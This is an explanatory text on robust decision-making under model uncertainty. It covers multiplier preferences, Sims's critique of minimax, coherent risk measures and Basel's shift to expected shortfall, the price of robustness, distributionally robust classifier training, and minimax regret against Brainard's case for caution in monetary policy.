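These theories differ in how much of expected utility's independence axiom they keep. Under that axiom, mixing each of two options with a third in the same proportions never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept it only for mixtures with an option whose odds are known. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them, with known odds, at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, for example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

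Maccheroni and colleagues weakened independence further. They require a person's ranking to stay the same when one known-odds option in the mixture is swapped for another, but only if the proportions stay fixed. This allows her caution to depend on the size of the stakes. At γ = 0.1, a person with multiplier preferences rejects the gamble in favour of a sure 1. If a fair coin flipped after the gamble is settled decides whether either option pays anything, she values the gamble at 0.56 and the alternative at 0.5, so she switches to the gamble. A person with maxmin preferences would never switch because of the coin flip.

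### Can choices reveal which it is?

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, identified what distinguishes multiplier preferences from the rest of the variational family. It is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options pay the same whenever some event fails to occur, their ranking should not depend on what that common payment is. Strzalecki adds this to the axioms for variational preferences, which are:

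- a complete and transitive ranking
- the weakened independence axiom
- continuity
- monotonicity (an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall)
- uncertainty aversion
- at least one strict preference
- a technical condition on sequences of shrinking events.

If at least three separate events matter to the decision maker, she satisfies all the listed conditions if and only if she has multiplier preferences. Her baseline model is then unique, and γ is unique once the units of utility are fixed.

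None of these axioms mentions KL divergence or exponentials. The sure-thing principle, together with the others, implies that she averages some increasing function φ of utility under a single probability model. Weakened independence implies that adding a constant k to every utility leaves her ranking unchanged. This requires

φ(x + k) = a(k) × φ(x) + b(k)

for every k, and the only increasing, concave solutions are a straight line and −exp(−γx), up to scale. The variational formula then turns the exponential into a KL penalty. Using any other divergence as the cost would violate the sure-thing principle.

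The same result makes distrust hard to detect. If all of a person's options are bets without stated odds, her choices fit two descriptions equally well. She may have utility u and distrust her baseline, or she may trust it completely and have the more risk-averse utility −exp(−γu). An economist who sees only how investors divide their money between shares and bonds cannot tell these apart, even with more data of the same kind.

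Strzalecki's solution is to also observe choices with known odds, where distrust plays no part. Suppose a person would pay $50 for a bet that pays $100 if a ball from Ellsberg's known urn is red. She is then risk-neutral at these stakes. If she would pay only $45 for the same bet on the unknown urn, the $5 difference implies a γ of about 0.004 per dollar. She acts as if her chance of winning were 40%, whichever colour she bets on. Strzalecki also proves a version without objective odds, in which the person trusts her probabilities for one source of uncertainty more than for another. He suggests using such experiments to check the values that macroeconomists infer from aggregate data.

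The distinction between distrusting a model and disliking risk matters to anyone giving advice, because more evidence about the urn can reduce distrust but gives a person who simply dislikes risk no reason to change her attitude.

### Sims's objection

The macroeconomist Christopher Sims accepts that worst-case reasoning may describe how people behave, but in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) he objects to recommending it to central banks.

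Part of his case is that maxmin behaviour violates the sure-thing principle and can lead a person into a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and holds a $100 bet on red and another on black, which together are certain to pay $100. If she considers each sale separately, she values each bet at $40 and would sell them for $41 each, giving up a sure $100 for $82.

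This argument is weaker than it seems. Strzalecki later proved that multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, so the complaint about violating it applies to maxmin and constraint preferences instead. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who ignored what she already held would also sell the two bets too cheaply. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, cites work by Menahem Yaari showing that expected utility is also open to some kinds of Dutch book.

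Sims's worry about beliefs is harder to answer. Following a worst-case rule means acting on the worst-case model, and that model may "obviously make no sense". At γ = 1, the person who put the chance of loss at 0.2 acts as if it were 0.999. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) worked out which prior weights on four models used at the European Central Bank would justify the minimax policy. They found that the policy was strongly oriented towards one of the four. Sims would use minimax calculations in this way, to suggest beliefs that policymakers might have overlooked, and would discard the results when those beliefs look absurd.

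He also thought economists were making policy robust to the wrong things. The monetary-policy papers he reviewed allowed for errors in the coefficients of linear approximations. They did not cover the possibility that interest rates would hit zero and leave a central bank unable to stop deflation, which he considered a much larger uncertainty. (The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero seven years later.) Because those papers measured everything as deviations from a fixed steady state, they also omitted the main effect of uncertain coefficients, which is on the average level of policy.

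Hansen and Sargent's reply is mostly indirect. Hansen and colleagues show that when the order of moves doesn't matter, a robust rule is also the ordinary optimal rule for a Bayesian who believes the worst-case model, so anyone can inspect and judge that model. Hansen and Sargent open a 2016 paper with a test proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, which says that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favourable prior is reasonable. They accept Sims's standard and try to meet it, mainly by choosing γ so that the available data could not easily rule out the worst-case model. By the measure used earlier for KL divergence, it would take about 45 plays of the gamble to rule out the 0.357 model, but only two to rule out the 0.999 model.

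Barlevy offers a more direct defence against the complaint by Lars Svensson, another monetary economist, that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control". Barlevy answers that a policymaker who cannot assign probabilities has no basis for calling the worst case unlikely. This answer is fair for someone who starts with only a list of scenarios, but it is less convincing for multiplier preferences, because a person with a baseline model has already made some judgement about what is likely.

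Barlevy also gives a case where Good's test does not apply. A hiker wakes up one mile from a straight road and does not know which direction it is in. Walking a mile and then following a circle around the starting point guarantees reaching the road within 7.28 miles, and the path with the best guarantee reaches it within about 6.40. But no probability distribution over the road's direction makes this second path the shortest on average, so there is no implied belief to examine.

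Sims's complaint about neglected uncertainties still stands, because the minimum in the variational formula covers all probability models close to the baseline but keeps the payoffs fixed. Sims pointed out that in the models he reviewed, output above its steady state counted as no better than output below it. If that assumption about payoffs is wrong, no value of γ will correct it.

### Doubtful priors and doubtful likelihoods

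In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use one penalty for doubt about the prior (the weights on the candidate models) and another for doubt about the likelihoods (the probabilities each candidate assigns to outcomes).

In the earlier case, the chance of loss is 0.2 or 0.3, with prior weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean payoff is 1.20. A person who doubts only the prior tilts the weights towards the model with the lower mean payoff. At γ = 0.1 she values the gamble at 1.19 and still prefers it to a sure 1. A person who doubts only the likelihoods tilts the outcome probabilities within each model, then averages using the original weights. At the same γ she values the gamble at 0.57 and rejects it. She considers any chance of loss, whereas the first person considers none above 0.3.

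Decision theorists define preferences over "states", and Hansen and Sargent take a state to be the unknown parameter that picks out a model. On this reading, the earlier axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki describe doubt about the prior, even though Hansen and Sargent's original work on misspecification had motivated them. Even a very broad prior would not remove the need to allow for misspecification, because when the possible distributions form an infinite-dimensional space, any prior gives zero probability to a large part of it.

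Hansen and Sargent's combined objective has one coefficient for doubt about the prior and another for doubt about the likelihoods. If the two are equal and both penalties use KL divergence, the objective reduces to entropic risk under the averaged model. In this example, the averaged model gives a 0.225 chance of loss, and the objective's value is 0.56. Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the coefficients separately and examining the worst-case prior and likelihoods at each setting, in the spirit of Good's test. With both coefficients at 0.1, the worst-case weight on the model with a 0.3 chance of loss rises only from 0.25 to 0.27, but the chance of loss within that model rises from 0.3 to 0.49. Someone who finds 0.49 implausible can lower the coefficient for the likelihoods without changing the one for the prior.

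## What is a coherent risk measure, and why did bank regulators adopt one?

A bank needs capital, which is its owners' money rather than borrowed money, to absorb losses on its holdings. Managers and regulators decide how much it needs by using a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into one amount of money. In the 1990s the usual rule was value-at-risk (VaR), which can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than a concentrated one. Financial mathematicians responded by listing the properties a sensible measure should have. Any measure with all of these properties gives the highest average loss across a set of models, a worst-case approach like the maxmin preferences of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

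### How value-at-risk can penalise diversification

VaR at 95% confidence is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Either loan alone loses nothing 96% of the time, so its VaR is 0. But borrowers repay both loans only 0.96² = 92.16% of the time, so the pair has a VaR of 100. A manager who wanted a low VaR would do better to lend 200 to a single borrower, because that loan has a VaR of 0 even though it has a 4% chance of losing all 200.

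The result also depends heavily on the confidence level. At 97%, each loan has a VaR of 100 and so does the pair, which makes pooling look excellent. At 90%, every figure is 0.

CVaR, which bankers call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, those cases are the 4% in which the loss is 100 and another 1% with no loss, so the average is 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16% in which the loss is 200 and another 4.84% in which it is 100, so the average is 103.2.

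| Portfolio | VaR at 95% | Expected shortfall at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

Two separate loans would need 160 in total, so pooling now lowers the requirement. A common shortcut defines expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or beyond VaR, but Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give that definition only for distributions in which no single outcome has positive probability. For one loan, the shortcut would average over every outcome and give 4 instead of 80.

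VaR also ignores the size of the losses beyond its cutoff. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh raise the cost of a major accident for their uninsured driver from $10,000 to $1 million. The 95% VaR stays at $2,500 because major accidents happen only 0.5% of the time, while the expected shortfall rises from $3,250 to $102,250.

A trader can exploit this by selling, for 10, a contract that obliges her bank to pay 1,000 with probability 0.9%. At 99% confidence the contract's VaR is −10, a gain, so on its own the contract appears to offer a sure profit. Its expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases, is 350.

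### The four axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four axioms for a risk measure ρ, where ρ(X) is the capital a bank needs against a random loss X.

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A portfolio that never loses more than another needs no more capital |
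| Translation invariance | ρ(X − c) = ρ(X) − c for any sure amount c | Adding $1 million in cash lowers the requirement by $1 million |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any k > 0 | A position twice as large needs twice the capital |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | A combined portfolio needs no more capital than its parts would need separately |

VaR satisfies the first three axioms. It also satisfies subadditivity when losses are jointly normal, which may be why its flaw seemed tolerable for so long. Subadditivity matters because it lets a bank give each trading desk its own risk limit and know that the whole bank's risk cannot exceed the sum of those limits. Without it, a bank might lower its capital requirement by splitting itself up. Putting each of the two loans above in a separate subsidiary would cut the capital required under VaR from 100 to 0.

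The mean-variance formula violates even a requirement as basic as monotonicity. Consider a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 99, so at γ = 0.1 the formula values it at 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −3.95, which is worse than having no ticket. Entropic risk, which the formula approximates, values the ticket at a sensible 0.10.

The axioms leave the degree of caution open. The mean loss and the worst possible loss are both coherent measures, and CVaR covers the range between them, from the mean when α is 1 to the worst case as α approaches 0.

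### A worst case over a set of models

Artzner and colleagues proved that when there are finitely many outcomes, a measure is coherent if and only if some set Q of probability models gives

ρ(X) = max over q in Q of E_q[X].

(With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs an extra continuity condition, and the maximum may become a supremum.)

A measure of this form is coherent. The mean loss under any single model satisfies all four axioms, and taking the maximum over models preserves them. Subadditivity still holds because, under the model that is worst for the combined portfolio, neither part's mean loss can exceed its own maximum.

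The proof of the converse starts from the portfolios that need no capital. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply that adding two such portfolios, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another, so they form a convex cone. This cone can be described by a list of conditions, each requiring some weighted sum of a portfolio's payoffs to be at least zero. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, so they can be rescaled into probabilities. A portfolio therefore needs no capital exactly when its mean payoff is non-negative under all of these probability models. Translation invariance then implies that any other portfolio needs just enough cash to make its mean payoff non-negative under all of them.

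A bank that accepts the four axioms therefore acts as if it doubted its baseline model, even if its managers have thought only about capital.

For CVaR, the set Q contains every model that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. The chance of default on one loan can rise from 4% to 80%, which gives the expected shortfall of 80. For the pair, the chance of a double default rises from 0.16% to 3.2% and the chance of a single default rises to the remaining 96.8%, which gives an expected shortfall of 103.2.

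The opening gamble pays 3 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. Its CVaR is −5 over the worst 20% of outcomes and −1 over the worst 40%. At 40%, the cap on reweighting is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the chance of a loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Someone using CVaR over the worst fraction α prefers the sure payoff of 1 unless α is above 0.8. At 20%, the gamble is worth −5 whether its good outcome pays 3 or 3,000, so large gains may not affect CVaR.

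The cap also prevents the neurotic breakdown that can occur with exponential utility, where the risk-adjusted cost becomes infinite. If a cost is never negative, its CVaR is at most 1/α times its mean, so the CVaR is finite whenever the mean is.

### Computing CVaR

Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute CVaR without first finding the worst cases. For a loss X,

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) E[ max(X − t, 0) ] }.

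This can be read as a bank setting aside t in advance and then paying 1/α for each unit of loss above t. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and reduces the expected later payment by the probability that the loss exceeds t, divided by α. The bank should therefore keep raising t until that probability falls to α, which happens at VaR. For the pair of loans, the expected total cost is 160 at t = 0, 103.2 at t = 100 and 200 at t = 200, so the minimum is again 103.2.

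The formula is useful because the bank can choose its portfolio and t together. If losses are linear in the amounts held and the bank replaces the distribution with sampled scenarios, the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even with many thousands of scenarios. Minimising VaR over the same scenarios is much harder, because VaR is not convex and a search can get stuck at a poor local minimum. CVaR is less convenient over several periods, because the CVaR of a total cannot be split stage by stage as entropic risk can.

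### Why entropic risk is not coherent

Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but fails positive homogeneity. At γ = 0.1, the opening gamble has a certainty equivalent of 0.81. Under positive homogeneity, doubling the payoffs to 6 and −10 would double this to 1.62, but it falls to 0.17. At ten times the original stakes, it is −33.9.

Entropic risk is still convex, so the risk of a mixture of two portfolios is never higher than the average of their separate risks. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh list convexity as an axiom in place of subadditivity. The two are equivalent for a positively homogeneous measure, but not otherwise. At γ = 0.01, the entropic risk is 6.6 for one loan of 100, 13.3 for two independent ones, and 22.8 for a single loan of 200. Splitting 200 between two independent borrowers therefore has a lower entropic risk than lending it all to one, as convexity requires.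 But two loans of 100 to the same borrower have a combined risk of 22.8, more than twice 6.6, which violates subadditivity.

A convex risk measure assigns a penalty to each model that departs from the baseline, as the variational preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues do. A coherent measure allows some models without penalty and excludes the rest. With a convex measure's penalties, larger positions justify larger departures from the baseline, so risk grows faster than the size of the position.

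Whether the lack of homogeneity is a defect depends on the use. A bank that holds ten times as many bonds may find them more than ten times as hard to sell in a crisis, which favours a convex measure. But a measure that is not homogeneous depends on the unit of account, so anyone who converts dollars to yen must rescale γ.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid proposed in 2012, restores homogeneity by letting γ adjust to the size of the stakes. For a loss X,

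EVaR = min over γ > 0 of { (1/γ) log E[ exp(γX) ] + (1/γ) log(1/α) }.

Doubling every loss halves the best γ and doubles both terms, so EVaR doubles too. EVaR is the worst mean loss over all models whose KL divergence from the baseline is at most log(1/α). Constraint preferences are therefore equivalent to EVaR, with a budget η = log(1/α). This explains why the investor with a KL budget kept fearing the same model when the gamble's payoffs doubled.

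EVaR is at least as cautious as CVaR at the same α. If a model raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/α, its expected log-likelihood ratio cannot exceed log(1/α), so EVaR's worst case covers every model that CVaR's does, and some others. For the gamble, both give −5 at the worst 20%, but at the worst 40% EVaR is −3.6 and CVaR is −1. EVaR is finite if entropic risk is finite for any one positive γ, so it avoids the breakdown in the regulator. If losses are so heavy-tailed that entropic risk is infinite at every positive γ, EVaR is infinite too, but CVaR is finite as long as the mean is.

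### Basel's move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that its members agree to write into their own rules. Under its 1996 standard, a bank could base its capital for trading risk on the ten-day 99% VaR from its own model. The crisis of 2007–08 exposed weaknesses in these rules, and in January 2016 the committee replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall as part of an overhaul called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The Basel Committee (2016) said the change would help capture "tail risk" prudently and keep capital adequate in periods of stress. The committee did not mention subadditivity in its announcement, so its stated motive was VaR's failure to measure the size of extreme losses rather than its treatment of diversification.

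If losses are normally distributed, the change makes almost no difference: the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, and the average of the worst 2.5% of losses is 2.34. The gap is larger when extreme losses are more common. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of fat-tailed returns, VaR is 2.62 standard deviations from the mean and expected shortfall is 2.91, or 11% higher. For the trader's contract, expected shortfall is 350, while VaR is −10.

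The 2016 package as a whole had a larger effect. The committee estimated that it would raise banks' total market-risk capital by a median of about 22% and a weighted average of 40%.

Expected shortfall is only part of the calculation in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. A bank must scale its expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months for its portfolio in a record going back at least to 2007, so the rule averages the worst losses under conditions that are already severe. The time horizon ranges from 10 days for large-company shares to 120 days for some credit products, which partly addresses the concern about positions that are hard to sell. Where a bank lacks the price data to model a risk and cannot produce an acceptable stress scenario, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

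The committee also limits how much diversification a bank can claim. It averages the expected shortfall of the whole portfolio with the sum of separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If the two potential losses of 100 in the earlier example came from two of these classes, the requirement would be 131.6, halfway between the pooled figure of 103.2 and the sum of 160, so the bank would get credit for half the benefit of pooling.

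The committee still requires VaR for the risk that a borrower defaults. This is odd, because defaults cause rare, large losses, the kind that make VaR penalise diversification in the two-loan example.

### Where adoption stands in December 2026

The original start date was 1 January 2019. The Basel Committee's revised standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), was due to take effect on 1 January 2022, but the pandemic delayed it to 2023. Several large jurisdictions missed that date too.

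| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | In force |
| United Kingdom | Standardised approach expected in 2027, internal models in 2028 |
| European Union | Due on 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026, without a start date |

The EU had already postponed the rules twice and had no legal power to do so again. On 4 June 2026, it instead adopted adjustments lasting three years, as the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* explains. The European Parliament and the member states had three months to object, a period that could be extended to six.

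The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lets any bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new framework use a multiplier that offsets the increase. The bank recalibrates the multiplier every three months against the approach it uses now. A bank that now relies on VaR models can therefore adopt expected shortfall while VaR still determines roughly how much capital it holds. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called the regulation a three-year delay, which is fair in economic terms, although the framework still legally applies from 2027.

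On 19 March 2026, three US agencies proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). The rule would cover the largest banks and others with more than $5 billion of trading activity or trading equal to at least 10% of their assets. The comment period closed on 18 June. The proposal has no start date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that risk teams struggle to get resources for a project without a deadline.

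Few banks use expected shortfall to set their capital, even where the rules are in force. Expected shortfall is part of the internal models approach, which needs supervisors' approval. The alternative is a standardised approach, in which regulators prescribe the formula and its weights. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the standardised approach would be the default in the United States, where a bank would need approval to use models at each trading desk. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the European Commission describes worldwide adoption of internal models as "very limited", and that the June relief has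 done little to encourage it in Europe.

The dispute over diversification has therefore moved to the standardised formula. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that the Commission is working on permanent changes and is likely to drop a rebate for banks that use this formula. Dealers want a new correlation parameter that would give them credit for spreading risk across asset classes.

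## What goes wrong when an objective is too cautious?

A decision maker can be too cautious by giving up too much to protect against events that rarely happen. A cautious objective may also fail to produce cautious actions. Someone who adopts one hoping for smaller, safer moves may find that it requires larger ones.

### The price of robustness

Suppose a builder prices a job with 100 items, each of which is equally likely to cost $1,000 more or $1,000 less than the estimate, independently of the others. The worst case, a $100,000 overrun, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, and an overrun above $30,000 has a probability of only about 0.1%. A builder who reserves enough for the worst case therefore sets aside $100,000 instead of $30,000, and needs some of the extra $70,000 on about one job in a thousand.

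Early robust optimisation took the worst-case approach. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a method that sets every uncertain number to its worst value at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced this with an uncertainty budget Γ, which caps how many numbers can go fully wrong together. (It has nothing to do with the risk-aversion coefficient γ.)

One of their examples is loading a cargo with a strict weight limit b. Item i has an estimated weight wᵢ, which may be off by up to dᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the planner loads the item and 0 if she leaves it behind. She must satisfy

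Σ wᵢxᵢ + (the sum of the Γ largest dᵢxᵢ) ≤ b.

At Γ = 0 she trusts the estimates, and when Γ equals the number of items n she has Soyster's method. Picking out the largest errors looks awkward, but their sum equals

min over t ≥ 0 of { Γt + Σ max(dᵢxᵢ − t, 0) },

which keeps the constraint linear. This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR multiplied by Γ, with items in place of random scenarios and α = Γ/n.

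If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For the builder, a budget of 30 gives a bound of 1.1%, well above the true figure of 0.1%. Independent errors largely cancel, so the budget only has to grow with the square root of n. A sharper approximation in the same paper shows that holding the risk to 1% takes a Γ of about 1 + 2.33√n. That is 24 numbers out of 100 but only 105 out of 2,000. With only five numbers, the budget has to cover all five, which is as cautious as planning for the worst case.

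Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on 200 items, a limit of 4,000 and weights that could be off by 10%.

| Budget Γ | Chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the cargo | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about half | 5,592 | none |
| 36.8 | at most 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 200 | none | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The first 86 units of lost value remove nearly all of the risk. Removing the last half a per cent costs another 223.

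The probability bound holds only if the errors in the estimated weights are independent. At Γ = 36.8, the loaded items have an estimated weight of about 3,900. If the planner's scales read light and every item weighs 10% more than estimated, the true weight is about 4,290 and the bound no longer applies. Soyster's plan would still stay within the weight limit.

### Robust training that changes nothing

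In machine learning, a decision maker may make sacrifices for robustness and get none. A classifier is a program that assigns labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its developers worry that future data will differ from the training data. In distributionally robust training, an imaginary opponent reweights the training examples to raise the classifier's average loss, subject to a limit on how far the new weights diverge from the old. When the limit is on KL divergence, this amounts to constraint preferences for classifiers.

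Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this opponent often makes no difference to which classifier is best. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, all the opponent can do is move weight from right answers to wrong ones. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a KL budget of 0.5, for instance, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has a worst-case error rate of about 50%, and one that is wrong 20% of the time has about 66%. The worst-case figures are alarming, but they put the classifiers in the same order as before. (Above an ordinary error rate of 61%, the opponent can put all the weight on mistakes, and every classifier scores 100%.)

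Developers can't easily train a classifier on its error rate, because small changes to the classifier usually leave that rate unchanged. Instead, they use a smooth loss that also measures how confidently wrong an answer is. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these losses, robust training with unlimited data and a fully flexible classifier still produces the best classifier for the original distribution. For limited data and two labels, they showed that any solution where robust training settles is also one where ordinary training could settle using a "steeper" loss, which penalises bad misses more heavily. The steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. These results are specific to classification. When developers train and test with the same loss, as in predicting a price, robust training can provide real protection,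 though the sensitivity to outliers remains.

Their remedy is to give the opponent less freedom. The developer sorts the examples into groups, perhaps by label, or by when and where somebody collected them, and the opponent may change only how common each group is. For one choice of divergence and a modest budget δ, the worst-case error becomes

ordinary error + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rate across groups).

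A classifier can now do better by making its error rates more equal, which the ordinary objective gives it no reason to do.

The table gives percentage error rates on three of the datasets. The number before the slash is the error on data like the training set, and the number after it is the error under the worst allowed change in how common each label is.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Unrestricted opponent | Opponent restricted to groups |
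|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting income) | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letter (recognising letters) | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Satimage (classifying land from satellite images) | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

In Hu and colleagues' 12 comparisons using the KL divergence, the unrestricted method always had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training, and it had a lower worst-case error rate in only two. The restricted method lowered the worst-case rate in 11, but usually noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. So the protection came from the developer's knowledge of what might change, and allowing for every conceivable change was a poor substitute for that knowledge.

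### Minimax regret

In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed a different way to soften worst-case reasoning. An option's regret under a given model is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available under that model. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Take the opening gamble, which pays 3 or −5, and suppose the chance of loss is either 0.1 or 0.3.

| Option | Mean payoff at 0.1 | Mean payoff at 0.3 | Largest regret |
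|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sure payoff | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Someone who maximises the worst mean payoff takes the sure 1, while someone who minimises the largest regret takes the gamble, because refusing it could leave her 1.2 worse off and accepting it only 0.4 worse off. If the stake can be split, the regret minimiser puts three quarters of it into the gamble, which limits her regret to 0.3, while the worst-case decision maker still puts in nothing.

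Minimax regret helps most when some disaster would ruin every option. Suppose a firm can spend 1 on an improvement that returns 10 in a normal year, and that a war would cost it 100 whatever it did. Its worst payoff is −101 with the improvement and −100 without, so it would not invest if it maximized its worst-case payoff. Its largest regret is 1 with the improvement and 9 without, so it would invest if it minimized its largest regret. Some proposals for training language models on uncertain rewards use regret for this reason.

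If the best attainable payoff is the same under every model, minimax regret ranks options exactly as worst-case payoff does. This is true for the hiker who has lost the road. His shortest possible walk is one mile whichever direction the road is in, so his regret is always the distance he walks minus one mile. Barlevy points out in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that the path with the shortest worst-case walk leaves out shortcuts that would let the hiker search many directions with little walking, because they lengthen the walk if the road lies in the last direction he tries. Minimax regret would select the same path, so it would also leave out those shortcuts.

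In other cases minimax regret isn't cautious at all. If a $1 lottery ticket might win $1,000, the largest regret is $999 from not buying and $1 from buying, so the rule favors buying, however small the chance of winning. The choice can also depend on options that nobody takes. If a third option is added that is worth 0 when the chance of loss is 0.1 and 3 when it is 0.3, the largest regrets become 2.4 for the gamble, 2.0 for the sure payoff and 2.2 for the third option, so the decision maker switches from the gamble to the sure payoff.

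### Brainard's case for smaller moves

Overspending on protection is an error you would expect from too much caution. In central banking, the effect of caution is harder to predict, because economists who all recommended it disagreed about whether it meant moving interest rates less or more.

William Brainard made the case for less in 1967. Suppose inflation is x points above target, and each point on the interest rate lowers it by k points on average, with variance σ² around that average. If the central bank raises its rate by r, the expected squared miss is

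(x − kr)² + σ²r² + a constant,

where the constant comes from shocks that the bank cannot influence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = x / (k + σ²/k).

With x = 2 and k = 0.5, a bank that knows exactly how much a rate change will do raises the rate by 4 points and expects to hit the target. If the bank is uncertain about that effect, with σ = 0.25, the best increase is 3.2 points. The bank then expects to miss the target by 0.4, but the smaller increase makes the outcome less uncertain, and the expected loss (leaving out the constant) is 0.80, compared with 1.00 for a 4-point increase. Uncertainty about outside shocks doesn't change the decision, because it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the bank does.

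Brainard limited his claim to certain kinds of uncertainty, but it became a general maxim. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) write that central banks often react less strongly or change policy only gradually when they are uncertain.

### Robust rules that react more

Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, tested the maxim in a small model of the US economy. One equation links spending to interest rates, and another links inflation to spending. The central bank doesn't know the slopes of these equations, so it wants a rule that limits swings in inflation, output and the interest rate even at the worst values within the slopes' 95% confidence intervals.

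Interest-rate swings are harmful, so a central bank that knows the slopes offsets only part of each shock. The worst slopes are those at which the rest of the shock does the most damage to output and inflation. Monetary policy is also more powerful at those slopes, but this matters less in Giannoni's estimated model. A bank guarding against the worst slopes should therefore offset more of each shock. With the response to output fixed at 0.5, the best rules are:

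| Rule | Rate response per point of inflation | Loss at the estimated slopes | Loss at the worst slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best if the estimates are right | 2.2 | 2.28 | 3.30 |
| Robust | 8.3 | 2.46 | 3.02 |

The robust rule's loss is 8% higher if the estimates are right and 8% lower in the worst case. Behaviour changes less than the jump from 2.2 to 8.3 suggests, because inflation varies much less under the robust rule and there is less to react to. At the estimated slopes, the standard deviation of the interest rate is only about 19% higher. Giannoni argues that this policymaker, who cares so much about situations in which policy would perform poorly, is more cautious than Brainard's. *Robust optimal monetary policy in a forward-looking model* (Giannoni, 2007) found that a stronger response remains likely when the bank is also unsure about the shocks.

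Other models give mostly similar results. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2000) found that robust policies were more aggressive in most cases but not all, and that they depended strongly on how the uncertainty was described. In *Optimal Monetary Policy for a Pessimistic Central Bank* (Vitale, 2014), a central bank with Hansen and Sargent's discounted risk-sensitive objective also reacted more strongly, much as the room regulator's gain rose with γ.

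An aggressive policy can still be gradual. Pearlman (2019) looked for an interest-rate rule that works across several models, weighting each model by how well it had forecast. The resulting rule was more aggressive than the rules designed for single models, but also more inertial, meaning it ties today's interest rate more closely to yesterday's.

### What decides the direction

Different objectives do not fully explain why Brainard and Giannoni disagree. Brainard minimised expected loss and Giannoni minimised the worst-case loss, but Ulf Söderström also minimised expected loss, and he found that uncertainty about the persistence of inflation calls for stronger reactions.

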